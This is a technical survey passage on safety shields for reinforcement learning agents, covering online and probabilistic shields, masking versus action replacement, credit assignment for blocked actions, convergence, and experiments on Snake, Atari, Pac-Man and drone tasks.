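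The available software still handles only fairly small problems. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TempestPy, a Python library that connects their synthesis tool Tempest to the standard interface for reinforcement learning environments. In one test, an agent had to cross a grid without being caught by a patrolling adversary. MiniGridSafe, a companion collection of grid worlds, generated the model automatically and treated the adversary as a hostile player. The shield TempestPy computed from this model allowed no risk of capture. Over five runs, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept away from the adversary, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it. But Tempest lists every state of the model, which Pranger and Könighofer write restricts shielded learning to small state spaces. They plan to move to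 symbolic methods, which describe large sets of states with formulas.

### Looking only a few steps ahead

Most states in a large game never occur in a given run. Online shielding skips them by computing the shield during operation, only for the current state and the next few steps. The number of steps needed depends on how long before an accident it can become inevitable. For the tank, the longest commitment lasts three seconds, so a three-step search gives exactly the shield in the table. A two-step search would wrongly allow the valve to open at 94 and 95 and to close at 3, and a second later no safe action might be left. A car that brakes from 30 metres per second at 5 metres per second per second needs six seconds to stop, so at ten decisions per second the search must cover sixty steps.

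Könighofer and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on a two-player version of Snake. The learning agent's snake only has to decide at corners and crossings, so the program analyses the next decision while the snake is in a corridor. It builds a small model of everything both snakes could do up to that decision and for a fixed number of steps after it, called the horizon. From this model it computes the probability of a collision for each available corridor and blocks those that are much riskier than the safest one. If the other snake makes a choice in the meantime, the program can update the result with little extra computation because it reuses most of the earlier calculation.

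The computation was timed 200 times for each setting on a laptop, and every run with a horizon of up to 17 steps took less than a second. At 20 steps the average was under a second, but the slowest run took about three seconds. Close to 30 steps the average exceeded ten seconds, because the time grows exponentially with the horizon. The length of the snakes had little effect on the time, although the number of possible positions grows exponentially with their length. With a horizon of 15, the shielded learner never lost through a collision and won about 96% of its games after training, compared with about 54% for the unshielded learner.

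They compare these times with the six hours for the shield by Jansen and colleagues, but this makes the online method look better than it should. The six hours covered every state, while the online shield has to compute again at each decision. At a second per decision, it would have used six hours of computing after 21,600 decisions, which a learner can easily reach in training. Its advantages are that it computes in the pauses between decisions and also works where the full table would not fit into memory.

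*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) recommends online computation for a related reason. Its shield receives the set of states that a perception system estimates the agent might be in. With 20 possible classes there are over a million such sets, so it is more efficient to compute entries only for the sets that come up.

A year after the Snake paper, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, applied a bounded search to games for which nobody had a model. The rules of an Atari game are hard to extract from its machine code, but an emulator can run the game forward from any point. They wrote 42 safety properties for 31 games, from "don't lose a life" to "don't let the gun overheat", and tested six trained agents, among the best available at the time. All six violated 24 of the properties, and only 4 properties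 held for every agent. Some agents met hard requirements, such as staying alive in a difficult game, but broke rules that need no foresight, such as staying inside the playing field.

Before each move, their shield tries out continuations on the emulator and blocks any action from which it finds no safe path within the bound. One safe path is enough because the game is deterministic once it has started and has no opponent to plan against. With 18 possible actions and a bound of five steps, there are up to 1.9 million paths. The shield first checks the path the agent would take anyway, which is usually safe.

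With a bound of five, the shielded agents kept all the rules whose violations have recent causes, with no further training. They did much worse on the other rules. In the full version of the paper, which counts 43 properties, one agent still violated 26 of them in every run with the shield on, and another violated 21. In the game Bowling, the mistake that makes a ball miss all the pins happens hundreds of frames before the miss, far beyond any bound that is practical to search. When the search finds no safe path, the shield allows the agent's own choice. It therefore guarantees only that the agent takes a path that is safe for the next few steps if one exists, which is much weaker than guaranteeing that the agent stays in the winning region.

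The computing time per decision varies widely between shields. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) covers shields that must estimate the state from unreliable observations before filtering actions. On TaxiNet, a benchmark for steering an aircraft along a taxiway, the simplest shield that tracks past observations took 9.4 microseconds per call on a server processor. The most thorough, which solves linear programs at every step, took 83.1 milliseconds. On a larger benchmark called Refuel, the thorough method was infeasible, and a sampling-based method took 383.9 milliseconds, too slow for a system that acts ten times a second.

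## Placing the shield in the learning loop

Synthesis produces a lookup table of the safe actions for every game state and label. Engineers can connect this table to a learning agent in two places. A preemptive shield gives the agent the list of safe actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it isn't on the list. Both shields enforce the same rule, but the agent learns different things from them.

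### Choosing from a list

With a preemptive shield, each step $t$ of the loop goes like this:

1. The environment is in state $s_t$, and the label function gives the shield the label $f(s_t)$.
2. The shield looks up the safe actions for this label and its own game state $g_t$, and passes the list to the agent.
3. The agent picks an action $a_t$ from the list.
4. The environment carries out $a_t$, moves to $s_{t+1}$ and returns a reward.
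5. The shield moves to its next game state, $\delta(g_t, f(s_t), a_t)$.

When the water tank's valve is closed and free to switch, the list contains both valve settings at 50 litres but only "close" at 95 litres.

A neural network usually gives each action $a$ a score $z_a$ and turns the scores into probabilities. To restrict it to the list, engineers set $m_a = 1$ for safe actions and $m_a = 0$ for the others, and use

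$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{m_a\, e^{z_a}}{\sum_b m_b\, e^{z_b}}$$

If the network gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the shield removes the first, the other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives a theoretical justification for learning from these masked probabilities. Policy-gradient algorithms adjust the network in the direction that raises the expected return. Because the agent samples its actions from the masked probabilities, the algorithm can treat them as the policy and compute the direction from them.

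Könighofer and colleagues note in their 2025 overview that several common algorithms already have masked versions, including proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, and deep Q-learning, which replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network. If an algorithm has no masked version, preemptive shielding can be hard to add.

### Checking the choice afterwards

With a post-posed shield, the agent chooses from all its actions. If the choice is safe, the shield passes it on. Otherwise the shield executes a fallback action that is safe in the current state and updates its game state with that action. For example, if the agent chooses to open the valve at 95 litres, the shield closes it instead.

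This arrangement works with any learning algorithm and with a policy that no longer learns. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the agent doesn't need any information about the shield.

The designer has to decide which safe action to substitute. Alshiekh and colleagues choose an arbitrary safe action for each situation and use the same one whenever that situation recurs. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues found two common choices in the literature, a random draw from the safe actions and the output of a separate failsafe controller. Of the two, only the failsafe controller works when there is no time to compute the whole set of safe actions. A single fixed action such as braking is simpler, but it has to be safe wherever the shield might use it. The water tank has no such action, because opening the valve is unsafe when the tank is nearly full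 and closing it is unsafe when the tank is nearly empty.

Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranking of several actions. The shield executes the first safe one and picks an action itself only if all of them are unsafe. Suppose a drone that can fly in four directions ranks north first, then east, then west, and flying north or east could make it hit a building. The shield sends it west. Ranking three of the four directions is enough to determine the drone's move, because if all three are unsafe, only one direction remains. The drone therefore always flies in the safe direction it estimates to be best, as it would with a preemptive shield.

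### Credit for a replaced action

When the shield replaces an action the agent proposed, the environment returns a reward for the executed action. The agent should assign the reward to that action, and Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield can otherwise disrupt the association between actions and rewards. It is less clear what the agent should record for the action it proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss giving it either a penalty or the same reward as the executed action. The agent could also record nothing for it.

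The cliff world from the first section shows the difference. The agent keeps a table of estimates that start at zero, each move gives a reward of -1, and the best route takes 13 moves. In the start cell, the shield replaces "right", which leads over the cliff, with "up".

| Update for the blocked "right" | Its estimate in the start cell | First move if someone removes the shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, higher than any action the agent has tried | Right, over the cliff |
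| A penalty of −100 | About −100 | Up |
| The reward of the executed "up" | −13, the same as "up" | Right or up, with equal probability |

If the agent records nothing, its estimates for other cells can go wrong too. Q-learning values a move partly by the best estimate in the cell it leads to, and every cell on the cliff edge keeps a zero for "down". If the shield replaces "down" with "up", the agent soon shuttles between the edge and the row above it, because returning to the edge always looks best. Taking the best estimate only over safe actions solves this problem, but the agent still isn't safe without its shield, because the zeros stay in the table.

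If the agent's chosen action is updated with the reward of the executed action, the agent has no reason to avoid unsafe actions. Suppose the shield replaces "down" above the cliff with "right", which is the best move there. The table then gives equal values to a safe and a deadly action in the start cell and in each of the ten cells along the edge. Without the shield, an agent that breaks ties at random would get past all eleven cells only once in 2,048 trips on average.

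Alshiekh and colleagues say the penalty doesn't guarantee a final policy without unsafe actions, even though it looks safest in this small table. The agent receives a penalty only for actions it proposes in states it visits. A neural network also shares its parameters between states, so a penalty in one state changes the action scores in others. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) analyses this effect for agents that train without a mask. Lowering the probability of an invalid action in visited states also lowers it in unvisited states where the action is valid. In the cliff world, penalties for "down" along the edge could make a network less likely to choose "down" in the last column, where the agent must move down to reach the goal.

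Penalising the agent for shield interventions often helps. Krasowski and colleagues compared ways of correcting actions on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor, with five learning algorithms. Replacing unsafe actions worked best on average, and a penalty for each intervention improved training further. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) lists constant penalties, penalties proportional to the size of the correction, and penalties specific to the filter. Proportional penalties make sense for continuous actions, where a safeguard may, for example, move a steering angle to the nearest safe value. The underlying problem is that many unsafe actions map to the same safe one and so earn the same return, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls "action aliasing".

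The shield has to stay on after training under either of the two rules that Alshiekh and colleagues discuss. A preemptive shield has to stay on too, because the agent never learns about actions the shield left off its list.

### Why the learner still converges

A shield interferes with the loop that learning algorithms rely on, so their usual guarantees might no longer hold. Alshiekh and colleagues show that they do, by treating the shield as part of the environment. The two together form a new MDP whose states are pairs $(s, g)$ of an environment state and a game state. For a preemptive shield, the new MDP has the old transition probabilities but offers only the safe actions in each state. For a post-posed shield, let $d(a' \mid s, g, a)$ be the probability that the shield executes $a'$ when the agent proposes $a$. The new transition probabilities are

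$$P'\big((s,g),a\big)(s',g') = \sum_{a'} d(a' \mid s,g,a)\; P(s,a')(s')\;\big[\,g' = \delta(g, f(s), a')\,\big]$$

where the square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Any algorithm that converges on every MDP of a certain kind also converges on this one if it is of that kind.

The first of the argument's two conditions is that the agent can observe $g$ as well as $s$. Suppose the agent controlling the water tank sees only the level and the position of the valve. At 50 litres with the valve closed, a request to open it sometimes succeeds and sometimes doesn't, depending on how many seconds ago the valve closed. The agent can't see that time, so it isn't dealing with an MDP in the states it observes. Adding the shield's countdown to its input solves this. The extra input is unnecessary if the rule only concerns single moments and the latest label determines the state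 of the abstraction, as in the cliff world, because $s$ already contains all the information the agent needs.

The second condition is that $d$ stays the same over time. If the agent submits rankings, the condition applies to the action the shield picks when every ranked action is unsafe. Some useful designs break it. For example, one fallback that Pranger and Könighofer suggest for their software picks the safe action with the highest estimated value, which changes as the agent learns. Q-learning can still converge with this fallback if it credits only the executed action, compares only safe actions and keeps trying all of them, because its convergence does not otherwise depend on the rule that picks the actions. Könighofer and colleagues also describe shields that become stricter or looser during training, and the argument covers these only once they stop changing.

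Convergence alone doesn't guarantee a good policy, since the best policy behind a shield could be much worse than the best safe policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two are equally good if the safety filter is perfect. A perfect filter changes an action if and only if the action could take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever.

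The result holds because running a policy in the filtered environment gives the same return as running the filtered policy in the original one. The filtered policy is safe, so it can't do better than the best safe policy. The best safe policy passes through the filter unchanged, so the learner can also choose it. The theorem requires bounded rewards, an environment and a filter that don't change over time, training runs that start in safe states, and the same filter after training as during it.

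A shield is perfect in this sense only if its abstraction is precise enough. The tank's shield forbids closing the valve at 3 litres even if the household never draws more than half a litre per second. If closing it at that level saves energy, the shielded agent will never find the best safe policy. With large neural networks, there is also no convergence guarantee for shielding to preserve, because deep Q-learning has no general proof of convergence even without a shield.

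### The 2017 experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues first demonstrated shields in reinforcement learning, testing them on five tasks. They do not report how many times they repeated each run, so the comparisons between learning curves are only indicative.

| Task | Learner | Time to compute the shield | Effect of the shield on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of 9 by 9 cells | Q-learning with a table | 2 seconds | Faster |
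| Grid of 15 by 9 cells | Q-learning with a table | 0.6 seconds | Faster, but most versions settled on a suboptimal path |
| Car driving around a block | Deep Q-learning | 2 seconds | Faster, with no crashes |
| Seaquest | Deep Q-learning | Not reported | None |
| Water tank | Q-learning and SARSA | Less than a second | Same final policy, much sooner |

On both grids, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order while obeying the rules about collisions and, on the smaller grid, bombs. It received a reward for completing the tour and a penalty for breaking a rule. Only the unshielded robots collected negative rewards.

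On the smaller grid, Alshiekh and colleagues also tried an unshielded robot with a much larger penalty for accidents. It never reached the maximum reward, although an ordinary unshielded robot and a shielded one both did. A large penalty can make a learner too cautious. The shielded robot, which submitted rankings of three actions, learned faster than both unshielded robots. Part of its speed comes from extra updates, because when the shield replaces an action, the robot can update the blocked actions as well as the executed one. If the shield blocks all three ranked actions, the robot can make four updates in a single step.

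On the larger grid, robots found the optimal path only when they ranked three actions and received no penalties for blocked ones. Robots that submitted a single action or received penalties settled on a worse path. The result for single actions fits the idea that arbitrary replacements distort exploration. The result for penalties seems to conflict with the benefit that Krasowski and colleagues found, and Alshiekh and colleagues don't explain it. The effect of penalties may depend on the task.

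The car's network received its position and the sine and cosine of its heading as four numbers, and chose among eight headings. It earned a reward for each clockwise step and a penalty for each counterclockwise step. Alshiekh and colleagues computed both kinds of shield for the car, and the shielded car in their plot learned without penalties for blocked actions.

The score in Seaquest didn't change, probably because the rules covered only when to surface, a minor part of the game. For the water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues made the heater's energy use a function of the state with several local minima. All the learners found the optimal policy, and those with a shield needed far less time.

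### Tempest and TempestPy

Researchers who want to repeat such experiments can use Tempest, a program from 2021 that computes shields. It builds on Storm, which calculates the probabilities of events in MDPs and similar models. Pranger and Könighofer believe Tempest is the only available tool that computes shields for probabilistic environments. Könighofer and colleagues used it with a standard masked version of PPO for the drone experiments in their 2025 overview.

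Despite such tools, shields remain rare in reinforcement learning research. Pranger and Könighofer attribute this to two barriers. The first is software, because most researchers in the field work in Python, but Tempest is a C++ program mostly run from the command line. Its users had to install its dependencies, write code to read its output table and connect it to their learning software themselves. The second is the model, because building one requires expertise in a specialised modelling language and good judgement about which details of the environment matter for safety. Both obstacles are real, but the diagnosis comes from the tool's makers, who offer no survey of researchers to support it.

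TempestPy, a Python library presented in June 2026, removes most of the first barrier. The user provides a model, a safety property and a threshold for acceptable risk. Before training, the library calculates the risk of every action in every state once and stores the results. A wrapper around the environment then applies the shield, either by giving a masked algorithm a list of safe actions or by checking the action the agent chooses. If no action meets the threshold, the masking wrapper allows the least risky ones.

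The user normally also has to write a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. An error in this function can break the guarantee even if the model and the shield are correct. The MiniGridSafe environments avoid this problem because the software generates the model from the environment's definition. The model matches the environment exactly, so experiments on these grids don't test how well a shield works with a model that a person wrote.

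Pranger and Könighofer report two such experiments, each averaged over five runs. In the first, an agent must cross slippery tiles next to lava, with a 0.1 probability of sliding in the direction a tile tilts. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. They trained agents with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 and without a shield. Both shielded agents reached a high reward early and had few accidents. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. The second is the experiment with the patrolling adversary described earlier.

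The paper's learning curves show that shields make agents safer and often let them learn in fewer steps on these tasks, but it gives no running times for computing the shields or for training.

### When a shield speeds up learning

Whether a shield speeds up learning seems to depend on how much of the task consists of avoiding accidents. Oh and colleagues compared two driving tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robots. In the first, a car earns more reward the faster it drives along a circle inside a square wall. In the second, it has to reach a goal among four pillars. Their strictest filter simulates the car taking the proposed action and then following a fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car can still stop safely.

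With this filter, the car had no accidents in five runs of each task. On the circle task, it learned much faster than an unfiltered car and ended with a higher return, because fast driving there leads towards the wall and an unfiltered car crashes in many of its attempts. On the goal task, the filter made less difference because the shortest path often avoids the obstacles anyway. The drone and Seaquest experiments follow the same pattern, since the shield handled the hard part of the drone task but only a minor part of Seaquest.

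A shield can also slow learning. Könighofer and colleagues warn that overwriting the agent's actions can slow exploration, and suggest replacing them with similar actions or the next in the agent's ranking. A fixed replacement concentrates the agent's experience on one action. If the shield replaces both "north" and "east" with "west", a drone that chooses uniformly at random among four directions goes west three times as often as south.

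### Taking the shield away

The clearest test of what a shielded agent learns is to run it without the shield. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) did this with the two-player Snake game in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. They trained each deep Q-learning agent for 270,000 steps. They counted steps rather than games because shielded games last longer early in training, so a comparison by number of games would have favoured the shield.

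They also tried to teach the agents about safety. In some runs, the agent received a penalty of −100 for every action the shield blocked, whether or not the agent had proposed it. They trained a cautious agent that concentrated on eating apples and a reckless one whose rewards encouraged it to cut off the other snake. The table gives the reckless agent's wins in 1,000 games after training. The percentages are the collision risk above which the shield blocked an action.

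| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield at 1% | 698 | 906 |
| Shield at 1%, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Shield at 50%, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

Every agent trained with a shield earned more reward during training than the unshielded agent. With the shield removed, however, each did worse than the agent that had never had one. The penalties closed less than half of this gap. The cautious agents showed the same pattern, although penalties from the stricter shield reduced their collisions considerably.

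Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties were hard to learn from because they applied to actions that could lead to a collision several moves later, rather than to the collision itself. The agents' tactics may be another reason. All three shielded agents learned to win by cutting off the other snake, which requires getting close to it and is dangerous without a shield to prevent collisions.

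In the final games, with a shield, each of the four agents won between 906 and 925 out of 1,000. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so training with the shield hardly mattered here. If training takes place in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, engineers could train the agent without a shield and add one before deployment. As long as the shield worked, this agent would be as safe as those trained with one, and it would be safer if the shield failed because of a broken sensor or a wrong model. Engineers can't do this on real machines, because the agent would have accidents during training.

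Adding the shield late can reduce performance, though this didn't show up in Snake. According to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a post-posed shield on a finished policy may force it into safe but suboptimal behaviour in dangerous situations. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies of control systems in which a policy unaware of its filter kept attempting the same unsafe action, so the system switched back and forth between the policy and the filter. For example, a car whose policy steers it into a wall may stop safely in front of the wall and stay there. Some further training with the shield on should teach it to drive around the wall.

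## Shields that allow a small probability of harm

A safety game lets the environment make any move the abstraction permits, however unlikely. Suppose the water tank's valve has a one-in-a-million chance each second of sticking in its current position. In the game, the environment can then keep the valve stuck until the tank floods or drains. The algorithm deletes every state, so no shield exists. Engineers could leave the fault out of the abstraction, but then the guarantee would not hold whenever the valve stuck. Könighofer and colleagues describe the same dilemma for sensors and actuators, where a model that assumes they never fail is too optimistic and one that assumes they always fail is too pessimistic to be useful.

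A probabilistic shield uses the probabilities in the MDP to determine how likely each action is to lead to an accident, and blocks the actions whose risk is too high.

### The risk of an action

Let $v_h(s)$ be the smallest possible probability of an accident within $h$ steps from state $s$, which the agent achieves by always taking the safest action. It is 1 if $s$ is unsafe, and 0 for every other state when $h = 0$. For the remaining cases, the risk of an action $a$ and the value of the state are

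$$r_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a)(s')\; v_{h-1}(s'), \qquad v_h(s) = \min_a r_h(s,a)$$

The highest probability of staying safe for $h$ steps after taking $a$ is therefore $1 - r_h(s,a)$. Suppose the wind blows a drone into a building 5% of the time when it flies north. The risk of flying north is 5% if the next cell offers a route with no risk, and 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 6.9%, if the safest route from there has a 2% risk. A model checker, a program that checks whether a model satisfies a formula or calculates the probability that it does, can compute these values for all states in time proportional to the number of states, actions and steps.

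The horizon $h$ is usually finite. If every step carries an unavoidable accident risk of 1 in 10,000, the risk over 20 steps is 0.2%, but over an unlimited run an accident is certain, and any threshold below 100% would again forbid everything. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting $h$ to the length of the mission, the battery life or the time a safety procedure takes. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, who introduced probabilistic shields in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), add that errors in an estimated model build up as the horizon grows. According to them, Bouton and colleagues independently developed a similar approach and applied it to autonomous driving.

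### Absolute and relative thresholds

With an absolute threshold $\varepsilon$, the shield allows the actions

$$\{\, a \mid r_h(s,a) \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

Jansen and colleagues preferred a relative threshold $\delta$ between 0 and 1, which compares each action with the safest one available:

$$\{\, a \mid \delta \cdot r_h(s,a) \le \min_b r_h(s,b) \,\}$$

With $\delta = 1$ the shield allows only the safest actions, and with $\delta = 0$ it allows all of them. The two rules can differ a lot in the same state:

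| Risk of the safest action | Allowed with $\varepsilon = 5\%$ | Allowed with $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Risks up to 5% | Only actions with no risk |
| 2% | Risks up to 5% | Risks up to 4% |
| 30% | Nothing | Risks up to 60% |

The last row is their reason for using the relative rule. In some states every action is dangerous, but the agent still has to act. A shield with an absolute threshold needs a fallback for such states, such as braking, landing or taking the least risky action. The relative rule never blocks the safest action, so the shield doesn't change the smallest achievable risk. This lets the program compute the shield for each state separately. The program can also lower $\delta$ during operation, without new calculations, if the agent stops making progress.

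### The first experiments

Jansen and colleagues tested relative shields on the arcade game Pac-Man and on a simulated warehouse. For Pac-Man, they counted the ghosts' moves in small mazes and turned the counts into probabilities that depended on roughly where Pac-Man was, such as near or far, north or south. The shield's model contained the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts but not the dots he collects, which affect only the score. For one maze, this left about $10^{12}$ states instead of $10^{50}$. The shield looked ten steps ahead, and the learner trained for 300 games.

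| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 by 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 by 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 by 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 by 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the average score in all four mazes, but a ten-step horizon was too short to keep three or four ghosts from encircling Pac-Man. The program may also have contributed by calculating the risk from each ghost separately and merging the results as if the ghosts were independent. The merged risk can be too low because the safest move away from one ghost can lead towards another.

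In the warehouse, a forklift had to deliver packages without meeting other forklifts in narrow corridors. Without a shield, it completed 16% of its runs. Shielding the two crossings nearest the exit raised this to 31%, shielding four raised it to 59%, and shielding eight raised it to 71%. Shielding more crossings made little difference, so it can be enough to compute a shield for the few places where accidents concentrate. Both experiments used a simple learner that relied on a few hand-picked features and lost almost every game of Pac-Man without a shield. The gains might be smaller for a stronger learner. The conference version, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020), reports the same results.

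Könighofer and colleagues tested absolute thresholds in their 2025 overview. A drone had to deliver a package between buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that the wind would displace it. The shields had a 20-step horizon, with $\varepsilon$ set to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. The unshielded drone learned the shortest and narrowest route but crashed repeatedly while learning it. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the drone flew around a building, which was safe but earned less reward. The other two shields let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than the unshielded drone. Drones trained with these two shields learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded drone and the one with $\varepsilon = 0$.

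### Small risks add up

The value $r_h(s,a)$ is the risk for an agent that takes the safest actions after $a$, but the shield doesn't make the agent do so. Suppose a hovering drone can either wait, which carries no risk, or try to drop its package, which ends in a crash 1% of the time and otherwise leaves it still hovering. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$ the shield allows both actions, because the drone could wait forever after one attempt, so the risk is only 1%. The same calculation applies at every step, so the shield allows the drone to keep trying. A drone that makes up to 100 attempts crashes with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, which is about 63%.

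A relative threshold would block the attempts in the garden, since waiting carries no risk, but it fails in other cases. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of three steps. At each of the first two, the agent can take an action with a 10% risk or one with none, which I will call a shortcut and a detour. The last step has an unavoidable 10% risk. Suppose the limit on total risk is 20%. One shortcut brings the total to 19%, and two bring it to 27.1%. With $\delta = 0.5$ the shield allows both shortcuts, because each is less than twice as risky as the detour once the last step is included. A shield that allowed either shortcut but not both would have to remember what the agent did at the first step.

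Könighofer and colleagues knowingly accept this gap. In their example, each of four steps offers an action with a 10% risk, and the limit for the whole run is also 10%. Their shield allows the risky action every time, and an agent that always takes it has a 34% chance of an accident. A shield could count past risks, but they object that such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and block actions because of dangers the agent has already survived. Their objection is fair for a single drone in mid-flight. However, an operator with 1,000 such drones could lose about 344 of them under a limit that seems to cap losses at 100.

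Jansen and colleagues also conceded that a sequence of bad choices could break the rule with high probability. They suggested a stricter test, which assumes the most dangerous later actions instead of the safest:

$$w_h(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a)(s')\; w_{h-1}(s'), \qquad \text{allow } a \text{ if } \sum_{s'} P(s,a)(s')\; w_{h-1}(s') \le \lambda$$

This does limit the total risk to $\lambda$, but it may leave the agent with no allowed action. In the garden, with a long horizon, it would forbid even waiting, because a drone that waits now could still make 100 attempts later.

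### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues asked whether a better shield could avoid this choice. In their framework, a shield receives the history of the run, including the probabilities the policy gave to its actions, together with the policy's next choice. It returns the choice to execute. For a limit $\nu$ on the total probability of an accident, they define two guarantees:

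- **Safety:** every policy stays within the limit once the shield is on.
- **Maximal permissiveness:** the shield never changes a policy that already stays within the limit.

An ordinary shield provides both when $\nu = 0$. Heck and colleagues prove that for every $\nu$ strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP for which no shield provides both.

Their proof uses only five states. A robot is sent left or right with equal probability, and each side has a safe exit and one that leads to a crash. The probability of a crash may be at most 50%. A policy that takes the dangerous exit on only one side, left or right, crashes in half of its runs, which is within the limit, but a policy that takes it on both sides always crashes.

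Suppose the robot is on the left and chooses the dangerous exit. If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with the left-only policy, which is within the limit. If the shield allows it, the shield must block the dangerous exit on the right to stop the policy that always crashes, which interferes with the right-only policy. Whether a policy is within the limit depends on what it would have done on the other side, and a single run doesn't show that.

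### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues therefore weaken one guarantee at a time. Their optimistic shield calculates as if the policy would take the safest actions on every path except the observed one, and their pessimistic shield calculates as if the policy would take the most dangerous actions on those paths.

For the optimistic shield, let $p_k$ be the probability that a run follows the observed path as far as its $k$-th state $s_k$. Let $v(s_k)$ be the smallest achievable risk in that state, and $q_k$ the smallest achievable risk after the policy's choice there. The shield allows the next choice as long as

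$$\sum_k p_k\,\big(q_k - v(s_k)\big) \;\le\; \nu - v(s_0)$$

In the run with two shortcuts, the smallest achievable risk is 10%, so with a 20% limit the right-hand side is 0.1. A policy that always takes the first shortcut uses up 0.09 of this. The second shortcut would add 0.081, so the shield blocks it. However, the shield never intervenes if a policy takes the first shortcut with probability one half and then always takes the second. The sum is then 0.0855 if the policy took the first shortcut and 0.09 if it didn't, both below 0.1, but the total risk is 23%, which exceeds the limit.

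The pessimistic shield adds up how much safer the policy's choices have been than the worst possible ones. With $w(s_k)$ as the largest possible risk in a state and $u_k$ as the largest possible risk after the policy's choice, it allows a choice only if

$$\sum_k p_k\,\big(w(s_k) - u_k\big) \;\ge\; w(s_0) - \nu$$

The largest possible risk in the example is 27.1%, so the policy has to lower the risk by at least 7.1 percentage points. The coin toss lowers it by only 4.05 points, so the shield replaces it with the detour. A policy that takes the detour without the shield's intervention lowers the risk by 8.1 points and may then take the second shortcut.

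Saturated shields lie between these two. A saturated shield keeps every policy it allows within the limit, and allowing any further policy would break that guarantee. For the robot, one saturated shield allows the dangerous exit only on the left, another only on the right, and others split the allowance between the sides. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no algorithm that computes one directly.

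| Shield | Total risk | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Can exceed the limit, but the choices on each path always fit some policy within it | Never changes a policy within the limit |
| Pessimistic | Within the limit | Only when the choices so far fit some policy that exceeds the limit |
| Saturated | Within the limit | No safe shield allows the same policies and more |

### Building a shield from past choices

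To get close to a saturated shield, Heck and colleagues build one up from recorded behaviour. The offline construction starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and goes through a log of situations and choices:

1. It adds the next recorded choice, and the choices that led up to it, to those the shield allows.
2. It calculates the total risk of the most dangerous policy that the extended shield would allow.
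3. If this risk is within the limit, it keeps the extension. Otherwise it discards it.

Every intermediate shield is safe. The result depends on the order of the log, because a useless risk near the beginning can use up the allowance for a useful one later. If the robot's log starts with the dangerous exit on the left, the shield will never allow the one on the right.

The online construction needs no log. It starts with the same strict shield and extends it after each episode, using the choices the agent proposed in that episode. The shield therefore blocks a new choice the first time and may allow it from the next episode on.

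Heck and colleagues prove that updating the shield immediately, though more convenient, can be unsafe. In the robot example, the shield would allow the dangerous left exit in a run that goes left and the dangerous right exit in a run that goes right. Allowing either exit alone is safe, but with both updates the robot would crash in every first run. If the shield changes only between episodes, its decisions for both sides are fixed before chance picks one.

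The limit $\nu$ applies to a single episode. A drone that reaches a 1% limit on every delivery has a 63% chance of at least one crash in 100 deliveries, so an operator has to consider the number of runs when choosing $\nu$.

Heck and colleagues also construct memoryless shields, which decide from the current state alone. These are safe too, take less storage and learn from fewer examples, but they can't allow a risk on one path and forbid it on another.

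### What the constructed shields achieve

They tested the shields on four models, each of which has a policy with no risk: a slippery corridor beside a pit (15 states), a power-management system (797 states) and two drone deliveries (1,859 and about 87,000 states). For agents trained for reward without regard to safety, the table gives the share of choices each shield allowed, with the resulting probability of an accident in brackets. The relative shield here uses the difference between two risks instead of their ratio.

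| Model | Limit | Ordinary | Relative | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 10% | 2% (0%) | 2% (0%) | 20% (10%) | 20% (10%) | 2% (0%) |
| Power management | 5% | 77% (0%) | 100% (48%) | 84% (5%) | 85% (5%) | 84% (4%) |
| Small drone model | 20% | 21% (0%) | 100% (24%) | 54% (16%) | 66% (20%) | 24% (5%) |
| Large drone model | 20% | 16% (0%) | 92% (14%) | 73% (20%) | 74% (20%) | 16% (0%) |

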